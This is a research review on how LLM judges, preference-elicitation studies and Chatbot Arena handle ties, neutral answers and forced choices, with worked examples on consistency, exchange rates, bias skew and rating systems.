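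That reduction starts from a high baseline, because asking about four criteria under forced choice usually caused more reversals than asking which summary was better overall. Compared with the overall question, the full method lowered disagreement in seven settings and raised it in one, from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o mini with the article first. The comparison is loose because answering four narrow questions is a different task from answering one broad question.

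Most of the gain in consistency came from ties. Judges called a tie in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9–29%. This makes the method close to useless for an evaluator who needs a winner for every pair, though the low coverage may be appropriate for one who wants to know where the summaries differ. Coverage was at most 11% on fluency, which is plausible because modern language models nearly always write fluently. It reached 69% on informativeness.

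The result also depended on whether the judge called ties on the right pairs. Across all criteria, when GPT-OSS-120b named a winner both times, it named different winners on about 10% of comparisons. For GPT-4o mini the rate was 42–51%, about what chance would produce. GPT-4o mini called many ties but still named winners on many pairs it could not tell apart.

The experiment shows that the combined method makes LLM judges more consistent. Because no people judged the summaries, it does not show whether human readers would also call the tied summaries equal.

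### Unstable winners between similar scores

When a judge scores two answers almost equally, its choice of a winner may not be meaningful. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how stable such verdicts are, using 29 questions, each answered once by GPT-4o mini and once by GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times.

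Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, and the average gap between paired answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually named a winner. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts for a question differed from the most common verdict. This share was above 20% for about a quarter of the questions and reached 56% for one.

Yagubyan describes these verdicts as forced choices, but the judges could apparently also answer "tie". With only two answers, the less common one could never exceed 50%. A tie option therefore doesn't guarantee a stable verdict.

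In this dataset, a majority vote over 11 comparisons matched the majority over all 50 about 95% of the time. Such a vote helps identify the judge's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

Yagubyan concludes that naming a winner can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality. That is reasonable for the questions with unstable verdicts. But scores near the top of a 10-point scale leave little room to express a preference, and for roughly a third of the questions a judge returned the same verdict all 50 times. A judge with no preference would not do that, so it must have either detected a difference or followed a fixed habit, and we cannot tell which from consistency alone.

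### When direct comparison finds a real difference

A study needs an independent measure of quality to tell these explanations apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* uses stored reference scores for replies to prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored each reply individually on a scale from 0 to 100, then compared 7,000 pairs directly.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
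| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when naming a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with each tie counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

When GPT-5 scored replies separately, it gave both replies the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared these replies directly, it named a winner 98% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for the pairs with the smallest differences in reference score to 94.1% for those with the largest.

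This is strong evidence against reading equal scores as indifference, but weaker evidence for forced choice, because the comparison prompt also allowed a tie, which GPT-5 seldom chose. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of comparing replies over scoring them separately, but provides little evidence about whether to remove the tie option.

The study's figures also suggest that GPT-5 named too many winners. About 520 pairs tied on both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores. GPT-5 called about 270 ties in its direct comparisons, but around 75 of these were on pairs whose reference scores differed. That leaves at most about 200 ties among the 520 pairs, so GPT-5 must have named a winner on at least 60% of them. Some of these winners may reflect differences that the reference scores missed, but they cannot be counted as correct.

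The advantage of direct comparison also depends on the task. In a small test, judges selected the best of four replies, either from separate scores or by comparing all six pairs. The study measured what share of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved. Separate scores achieved 80% and comparisons 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and 26% and 12% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. But in a larger test on 3,741 prompts, where only some of the comparisons were available, comparisons achieved 51% and scores 21%. The first test is too small to outweigh the second, but direct comparison clearly isn't always better.

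### Is there a difference, and can the judge detect it?

These findings are compatible because the effect of a tie option depends on the replies and on the judge.

| | The judge can tell the replies apart | The judge cannot tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One reply is better** | A winner is informative, and a tie would lose that information | A forced winner reflects chance or habit, and a tie reports the judge's limits |
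| **The replies are equally good** | The judge may pick a winner on an irrelevant feature such as length, even with a tie option | A tie is correct, and a forced winner is false |

The 3,662 pairs belong in the top row by construction, and GPT-5's accuracy shows that most of them belong in the top left. The news summaries are harder to place. Four capable models wrote them to the same length, so many may have been about equally good. But most of the judges were small or older models that could have missed real differences. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so they were probably about equally good, though this isn't certain.

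An evaluator can partly separate real preferences from guesses by swapping the order of the replies. Evaluators commonly keep forced choice, judge each pair in both orders and count every reversal as a tie. This catches all the guesses from a judge that always picks the same position when it has no preference, but only half the guesses from a judge that picks at random. If a judge guesses at random on 20 pairs of equally good replies, about 10 will still have a consistent winner. Requiring the same winner in four comparisons, two in each order, would reduce this to two or three.

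The two ways of obtaining ties can give quite different results. With the article first, GPT-5 mini picked a consistent winner on 73% of the summary pairs under forced choice but on 48% with "Equal" available. Without reference labels, we don't know how many of the extra winners were actually the better summaries.

Telling the rows apart requires outside information, such as expert ratings or a deliberate error in one of the replies.

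### Some judges call ties far more readily than others

Even if a tie is the right answer for some pairs, judges differ greatly in how often they give it. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took chatbot replies to 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement at different points in each reply. Eight judges compared the resulting versions in pairs. One question was which version better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the reply, and another was which was better overall. The advertisement was labelled as sponsored in one condition and unlabelled in the other.

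| Judge | Ties on usefulness, labelled | Ties on usefulness, unlabelled | Ties on overall preference, labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.1% | 37.9% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 18.2% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.4% | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.8% | 62.5% | 0.6% |
| Grok-4.1 | 49.5% | 84.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9% | 91.1% | 2.7% |
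| Llama-4-Maverick | 72.3% | 79.1% | 0.2% |

All eight judges received the same pairs and the same instruction to answer "Tie" when uncertain or when the difference was minor. The text around the advertisement was also the same in both versions, so a tie on usefulness is easy to defend, but it is also reasonable to think that an advertisement in the middle of a set of instructions makes them harder to follow. The judges seem to apply very different thresholds for when such a difference counts. No judge, including those that often answered "Tie", gave that answer for more than 38% of the pairs that people called ties.

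Different thresholds for calling a tie can change an evaluation's result even when judges agree about which model is better. Suppose two judges each compare models A and B 1,000 times, and both prefer A in two thirds of their decisive verdicts. The first calls a tie 3% of the time and the second 91%, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini did on unlabelled usefulness. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 66.2% with the first judge and 51.5% with the second. Dropping the ties gives 67% with both, but the second judge's figure is based on only 90 verdicts and has a 95% range of about 57–76%.

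Judges that call ties freely also do better on the order-swap test. When judging unlabelled usefulness, Gemini called ties 91% of the time and contradicted itself on 12% of pairs after a swap. When judging overall preference, it called ties 2% of the time and contradicted itself on 33%. The lower rate probably reflects the frequent ties rather than better judgment, because a judge that nearly always answers "tie" has few chances to contradict itself.

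A judge's threshold for calling a tie can also change with its settings. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports that GPT-OSS-120b's ties on the same pairs fell from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. Longer reasoning may have uncovered real differences or produced reasons for choosing between equal summaries. The study ran each setting only once and had no labels to check which explanation was right. GPT-4o mini's ties also depended on where the article was placed. It answered "Equal" in 12% of comparisons when the article came first and in less than 1% when it came last.

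A judge could also use ties to favour itself, by calling a tie whenever it would otherwise have ruled against its own reply. GPT-OSS-120b wrote some of the summaries it judged, and it called ties slightly more often on pairs that included one of its own, by 3.1 percentage points with the article first. But GPT-4o mini, which wrote none of the summaries, showed a difference of 3.0 points on the same pairs, so the cause was probably the summaries themselves rather than self-preference.

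Before relying on a judge's ties, an evaluator could measure its threshold for calling a tie, using pairs whose answers are known. The judge should always call a tie between two identical replies, but not between a reply and a copy with one wrong date, if the date matters to the user. Running both kinds of pair in both orders would show whether the judge calls too many ties or too few. Repeating the check after changing the prompt, model or reasoning effort would show whether the threshold has moved.

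## Measuring language models' own preferences with and without a neutral answer

Evaluators can check an LLM judge's ties against pairs of replies whose quality they already know. They have no such check when they ask what the model itself prefers, for example whether it would rather save ten people in one country or ten in another. Researchers usually ask such questions in forced-choice form, and they disagree about what the answers mean. A forced answer might reveal a preference the model was trained not to volunteer. It might be an artefact of the question format that disappears when the format changes. Or it might show a disposition, meaning how the model tends to choose when it has to act, whether or not the choice reflects anything like a preference.

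### Why researchers make models choose

Developers train chatbots to avoid taking sides, so an open question about values often gets a hedged reply. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, argue that a forced choice gets around this training. They asked eight models "Which of these two films do you prefer?" about pairs drawn from 200 films, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". All eight favoured critically acclaimed films over box-office hits without critical recognition. GPT-5.4 did so in 87.8% of direct comparisons. This pattern might not have appeared if the models had been allowed to say that they have no personal tastes.

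Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the same format to weightier matters. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each event x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², so that

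P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this model lets some events have less certain utilities than others. A gap of 1 gives a 92% win rate if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2.

This formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, meaning the model can rank more of the pairs. The forced-choice format only weakly supports the second claim, because a model that could not rank two events would still have to name one.

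### How a slight lean becomes an exchange rate

The best-known result is about how models value lives in different countries. For each country X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X to the utility of saving N people there, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

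The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to a and b. If two countries have the same slope a and their b values differ by a gap g, the exchange rate is e^(g/a). A gap of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1 if a is 0.5, but about 3 to 1 if a is 1. A model whose preferences hardly depend on the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" in near-ties as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns these near-ties into 50–50 splits. As evidence for their interpretation, they show that this averaging made the utility model better at predicting other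 choices.

Ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern if it outweighed a weak preference for the car, and averaging would then hide that preference. The small-bonus test would help distinguish this from indifference, because if GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100.

### A midpoint that removes the ranking of countries

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the missing neutral answer explained the ranking of lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on a four-step scale and on a five-step scale that differed only by adding a midpoint labelled "No preference". On the four-step scale, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others. On the five-step scale, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

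They conclude that the format largely created the ranking. They also found that, on 180 opinion questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full answer often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

But random tie-breaking does not easily explain the four-step result. Khan and colleagues compared every pair in both directions, so a model that broke ties by position alone would have given all the countries similar scores. The countries' names must have affected the choice, unless the differences were chance variation in about 60 ratings per country. The researchers averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so they did not test whether the 10-to-1 figure was right.

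A score of 100% for "No preference" is also ambiguous. GPT-4o may treat lives as equal whenever it can, or it may have learned to give this answer to any question that compares nationalities. Changing the numbers would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that weighs lives equally would choose to save a hundred people in Japan over one in France rather than answer "No preference".

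### What happens when neutral answers drop out of the ranking

*Mind the Gap* extends the comparison to 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Each model ranked the values in two ways. In the abstract task, it selected which of two values should generally take priority. In the concrete task, it chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas facing an AI system, such as whether to report a lie or let it continue in order to save a life. The study then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

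| "Equal" and "Depends" allowed | Agreement between the two rankings |
| --- | --- |
| In neither task | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the abstract task only | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models often gave neutral answers to the abstract questions, which is reasonable because a question like "truthfulness or privacy?" omits the details that would settle a real case. The study dropped these answers before ranking the values, so the second row uses only the comparisons in which a model chose a value even though it could have answered neutrally. The resulting priorities matched the model's forced choices in the dilemmas better than priorities based on forced answers to the abstract questions did. Forcing a choice therefore added noise to the abstract task, but the forced answers in the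 dilemmas contained real information.

The third row is harder to interpret, because the study dropped neutral answers to the dilemmas too. It excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral 98% of the time would have only 60 dilemmas left to rank 16 values. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items can easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that too few answers remained, and *Mind the Gap* calls the correlation unreliable in this case.

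Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking directly. Each value appears in 150 abstract questions (15 rivals, two orders and five wordings). Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Value | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win rate, neutral dropped | Win rate, neutral as half-wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | 60 | 20 | 70 | 75% | 63% |
| Creativity | 1 | 0 | 149 | 100% | 50% |

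Creativity ranks above truthfulness because of a single win. The study excludes neutral answers because keeping them would create widespread ties in the ranking. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would avoid many of these ties, since values with different records usually get different scores. Repeating the analysis with neutral answers counted this way would show how much of the rise to 0.7, and of the later fall, depends on excluding them.

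### Social bias and "Prefer not to answer"

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a neutral option makes models' biased answers disappear. If it did, there would be a strong case for calling those answers artefacts of the forced choice. They used five sets of questions about gender, race and religion that did not contain enough information for a correct answer. Models chose between two options, with or without a third, "Prefer not to answer".

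The table shows their gender results averaged over ten models. The skew is the difference between the two options' shares of the definite answers, so a skew of 60 points means an 80–20 split.

| Task | Declined to answer | Skew, forced choice | Skew of remaining answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped sentence or its opposite (StereoSet) | 6% | 59 | 60 |
| The same, from online comments (RedditBias) | 20% | 72 | 76 |
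| Who fits a story that lacks the answer (BBQ) | 95% | 23 | 12 |
| Who gets an advantage, such as a job (DiscrimEvalGen) | 87% | 26 | 19 |
| Who wrote a toxic sentence (DecodingTrust) | 29% | 89 | 94 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option has only a marginal effect on the remaining answers, so a high rate of declining does not show a lack of bias. The results for toxic sentences support this well, since models declined to answer 29% of the time but blamed men almost every time they did answer.

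The conclusion fits BBQ less well, because the skew there fell by more than five points in nine of the ten models, although some gave so few definite answers that their remaining skew is imprecise. The option to refuse also greatly reduced the number of biased answers. At the average rates, 1,000 forced answers would split about 614 to 386. With the option, about 946 would be refusals and the other 54 would split about 30 to 24. Refusing is therefore weak evidence of a model's leanings, but it can still prevent most of the harm.

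The same study compared forced choices with separate questions. When models were asked "Should the school hire Mary?" and then the same about James, they usually treated the two alike. When asked which of them to hire, they were much more likely to favour one gender. Marcuzzi and colleagues take this as a sign that comparison brings out hidden bias. Answering "yes" to both could also be described as a tie, which the comparison makes the model break. Either way, the practical result is the same for a school with one post to fill.

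Models also described some of their choices as random when they were not. When a model claimed to have picked at random on StereoSet, it chose the same option in both orders 59–82% of the time, whereas random picks would match about half the time. Telling models to answer randomly often failed too, but it reduced the StereoSet skew of GPT-OSS-120B from 65 points to 3 and brought the skew of two recent Qwen models close to zero.

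### Reporting no preference while the choices still move

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, show that a model can correctly report no preference and still show one when it has to choose. They asked models to simulate a user whose preferences the prompt had set, so the correct report was known by design. A model that shows this pattern is therefore not necessarily hiding something.

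In one example, the user had to pick a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The researchers changed only the user's attitude to risk and measured how much the choice of colour changed, counting more than 15 percentage points as a shift. Neutrality required only that an unrelated trait make no difference to the choice. The split did not have to be even, since a user who doesn't care may always take the same colour.

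| What the prompt said about the unrelated preference | Share of 477 test cases that shifted, across five models |
| --- | --- |
| The user prefers one side | 0–3.6% |
| The user has no preference | 37.7–76.3% |

Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The gap appeared even when models understood the prompt. In 515 of 800 further tests, models reported the user's neutrality correctly at least 90% of the time, but their choices still shifted by more than the threshold.

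To find the cause, the researchers blocked the part of the network that lets the model use the risk description when it compares the options. This reduced the shift by 72–88% and left the reports of neutrality accurate. It also largely removed the effect of risk on questions where risk should matter, so the intended and unintended effects seem to depend on the same part of the network.

A stated preference hides this influence by outweighing it. Suppose the risk description raises the log-odds of choosing tangerine by 2 for a bold user and lowers them by 2 for a cautious one. With no other influence, the chance of tangerine is 88% for the bold user and 12% for the cautious one. If a statement that the user loves bright colours adds 8 to the log-odds, both chances exceed 99%. A statement of neutrality adds nothing to either side, so the rest of the prompt determines the choice.

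Label colours can distort an experiment. In simulated investment decisions, models chose the riskier fund more often for bold users than for cautious ones. The gap was 95 percentage points when that fund had a vivid brochure label, but 69.5 points when the labels were swapped, even though the models were told that the colours were random and that the user didn't care about them. Three of the five models accounted for most of this 25.5-point change.

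Adding an answer for indifference did not solve the problem, because it either left the shifts large or, in OLMo-2-32B, reduced the response to risk on relevant questions to 13–29% of its usual size. The size of the shifts also depended on the traits. Two models showed almost no shift when the colours were red and blue of equal intensity.

The users were simulated, so the results do not measure the models' own preferences. But they weaken the argument that a forced ranking shows a model's "No preference" answer is false. GPT-4o's forced ranking of countries could come from associations with the countries' names that affect its choice only when it has no other basis for choosing.

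### One ranking or several

Even a model that gives a definite answer every time may not have a single set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model's answers may come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses each of these three rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
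| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Overall winner | A (67%) | B (67%) | C (67%) |

Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although no single ranking contains a cycle. A neutral option might not reveal the overall cycle, because every ranking places one item in each pair above the other.

Chawla and colleagues forced seven open-weight models to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model's choices reflect a single ranking with random noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

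The researchers then hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. Their model allowed up to five rankings, and within each ranking the chance of choosing i over j was

α/2 + (1 − α)p,

where p is the Bradley–Terry probability and α is the share of choices that the model makes by a coin flip. In most cases this predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

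The gains on half-lives are a reason to doubt that several rankings mean several value systems, because isotopes have correct half-lives and multiple rankings there probably reflect inconsistent mistakes. No independent evidence yet confirms that the inferred rankings exist inside the models, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce the same pattern. The coin-flip term also assumes that "random" choices are split evenly, which the results on claimed randomness contradict. Not every model needs several rankings, since one was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas.

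Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by changing the options. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three less appealing and three more appealing variants of each. Models then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a more appealing version of that outcome to the same alternative. The seven versions, ordered from least to most appealing, passed only if the win rate never fell from one to the next.

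| Model | Sequences that passed, without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a strict test, because a drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. Still, the largest model did not do best, which conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning made choices more coherent, but more coherent choices are not necessarily fairer. In tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues, the average skew on StereoSet was 59 points when models reasoned step by step and 23 when they answered directly.

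### Where a forced answer carries over

If forced choices reveal something like a goal, they should predict what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, checked whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used forced choices to estimate how each of seven models ranked outcomes, and these rankings predicted further forced choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

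| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the result |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95% range of 48.7–53.6%, so the promised outcome had little or no effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference. But three of the four groups of outcomes described lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually good. The gap between high- and low-ranked outcomes may have been too small to affect the writing. A clearly harmful cause did lower its quality.

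Forced choices predict other choices better than they predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on performance. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-ranked option in answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. But Jee and Shaw got a different ranking of films when they asked models which film to recommend to a general audience.

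The task in which a question appears also affects the preferences measured. Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities when they reworded the questions, translated them or placed them among unrelated software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the choices as part of a writing task, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of 4 lives to 1 in one context could be about 10 to 1 or 1.6 to 1 in another.

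On this evidence, a forced answer is best read as a disposition in the context tested. An artefact of the forced format alone would not explain why models kept blaming men for toxic sentences when they could decline, or why their forced choices in dilemmas matched priorities they had volunteered. But the evidence does not establish a hidden preference, since the rankings did not motivate better work, and a model can correctly report that it is neutral even when its choices lean one way.

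How much the disposition matters depends on what the deployed system can do. A program that must send the only ambulance to one of two callers cannot answer "It depends", so forced choices between callers are a realistic test. A chatbot that advises on hiring can call both candidates suitable or ask what the job requires. A forced-choice test would leave out the chatbot's most common answer, while a test that counted only refusals would not show which candidate the chatbot names when the user insists.

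## What ties mean in chatbot arenas

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for a tie or "both are bad" instead of naming a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 19% of votes between May 2023 and August 2024 were ties and 17% were "both are bad". The voters wrote their own prompts, but the site did not ask them to explain their votes.

### Four buttons and one rating

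On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees replies from two anonymous models side by side. The site offers four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. It reveals the models' names after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Elo shows most simply what a tie does to a rating. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two ratings:

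expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

After each vote, a model's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the step size. Suppose model A is rated 1,200, model B is rated 1,000, and K is 20. A's expected score is 0.76.

| Vote | Change in A's rating | Change in B's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is better | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| Tie | −5.2 | +5.2 |
| B is better | −15.2 | +15.2 |

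A loses more points from a tie than it gains from a win, but this can still be fair. If A wins 60% of the votes, ties 32% and loses 8%, the gains and losses cancel out and its rating stays at 1,200. Ties become a problem when their number depends on something other than the models. If visitors switch to easier prompts and ties rise to 60%, A's lead settles at about 110 points instead of 200, even though it still wins the remaining votes by 7.5 to 1.

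### Ratings predict slightly better without draws

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether a draw should change ratings at all. They used three sets of arena votes: 106,000 on text chats, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws.

The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each one from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. They did this once with updates after every vote and once without updates after draws. Both runs included draws among the votes to be predicted. Most of the rating systems predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected scores differed by less than a set margin.

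| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
| --- | --- |
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These gains are small. On the image votes, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%, or five more correct predictions per 1,000 votes. They are probably real, though. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so fewer updates alone don't explain the gains. Ignoring draws also helped at every margin the researchers tried, and it slightly improved predictions of who won the decisive votes.

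The benefit may be even smaller for a public leaderboard. Arena doesn't use Elo, which gained the most. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once, which reduces the influence of any single draw. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu fitted ratings to the Arena log with and without draws, the two sets correlated at 0.999. Draws therefore have little effect on the order of the models, though they can still change the size of the gaps between them.

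The result shows that pulling two ratings together after every draw makes predictions slightly worse. A draw may still carry information about the prompt or about how similar the replies were, which none of these four systems records.

### Easy prompts and close models

Tang and colleagues suspected that draws mostly reflect the prompt. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. Both results make sense, because any capable model can name the capital of France, and there is only one right answer.

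That example is both easy and objective, so the two ratios may partly measure the same effect. The difficulty labels are also only one model's estimates. Tang and colleagues found no significant effect at most other ratings, though the most subjective prompts had fewer draws.

The gap between the models' ratings mattered much less. The draw rate was almost flat, and even in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps it was only 4–11% lower in relative terms. This seems to contradict Rao–Kupper and Davidson, in which ties are most common between equally strong models. But those models also predict little change over small gaps. If equal models tie 36% of the time and ratings count ties as half-wins, they predict these tie rates:

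| Gap in rating points | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 50 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% |
| 200 | 28% | 25% |

If the largest gaps in the data were around 100 points, the observed dip is about what the models predict. If they were around 200 points, the dip should have been a fifth or more, and the models' predictions are wrong for these voters. The correlation in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* cannot distinguish between these cases, because it measures how consistently ties become rarer as the margin grows, not how much rarer they become.

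The draws in this study also almost certainly include "both are bad" votes, because the draw rate was 30–40% and plain ties were only 19% of votes on Chatbot Arena. Harder prompts probably get fewer plain ties but more "both are bad" votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts, compared with 17.2% on English prompts overall. Plain ties may therefore be more concentrated on easy prompts than the ratio of 1.37 suggests.

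### Models that write alike

Draws also depend on how similar the replies are. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used the same log of 1.8 million votes to compare related models with unrelated ones. Counting both kinds, draws made up 44% of votes between versions of one model, 43% between sizes of one model and 35% between unrelated models. Related models are often close in strength, but most of the difference remained among pairs with similar gaps in strength. Pairs that worded their replies more alike also had more draws.

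Yet when voters did pick a winner between related models, they favoured the stronger one more often than its rating implied. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other opponents.

Draws can become more common while the remaining votes become more one-sided if related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Suppose model A's replies are better than model B's by 0.3 units on average, and voters call a draw when the difference is less than 0.5 in either direction. If the difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, voters call a draw 37% of the time and A wins 67% of the remaining votes. If the standard deviation is 0.75, because the two models share many strengths and weaknesses, draws rise to 46% and A's share of the remaining votes rises to 73%.

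Counting draws as half-wins hides part of the difference between two versions of a model, which matters to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. With draws left out, the log-odds of votes between versions were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts. With draws counted as half-wins, they were 1.19 times the prediction.

Bakshi and colleagues also show that draws contain usable information. They let each type of model pair have its own tendency to draw and its own degree of one-sidedness, then predicted votes they had held back. This improved the predictions by only about 0.1% overall, but by more for related models. Letting only the tendency to draw vary gave almost all of the improvement. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they scored the predicted probabilities of draws as well as wins, so the two results don't conflict.

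### The same models, judged more harshly

Neither a plain tie between two good replies nor a vote for "both are bad" picks a winner, but the two votes reflect opposite judgements of quality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu treat "both are bad" as a threshold judgement, where a voter chooses it if even the better reply falls below the standard they expect, and otherwise compares the two.

To see whether that standard changes over time, they kept only the 1,260,967 votes on models that did not change, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to alter. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of plain ties barely changed (−0.09 points), so the increase came almost entirely from decisive votes (−1.62 points). The "both are bad" share rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, and overall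 it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Harder prompts or a different crowd of voters could produce the same rise, so the researchers narrowed the comparison in several ways.

| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts only | 1.30 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
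| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise within the same voter is good evidence that people became harder to please, since a change in who votes cannot explain it. Newcomers also started out harsher, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. However, the log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share, and it does not include the prompts, so the analysis relied on tags for features such as language and difficulty. It is also unclear whether voters raised their standards or just noticed more flaws. The log ends in August 2024, and the trend may have changed since.

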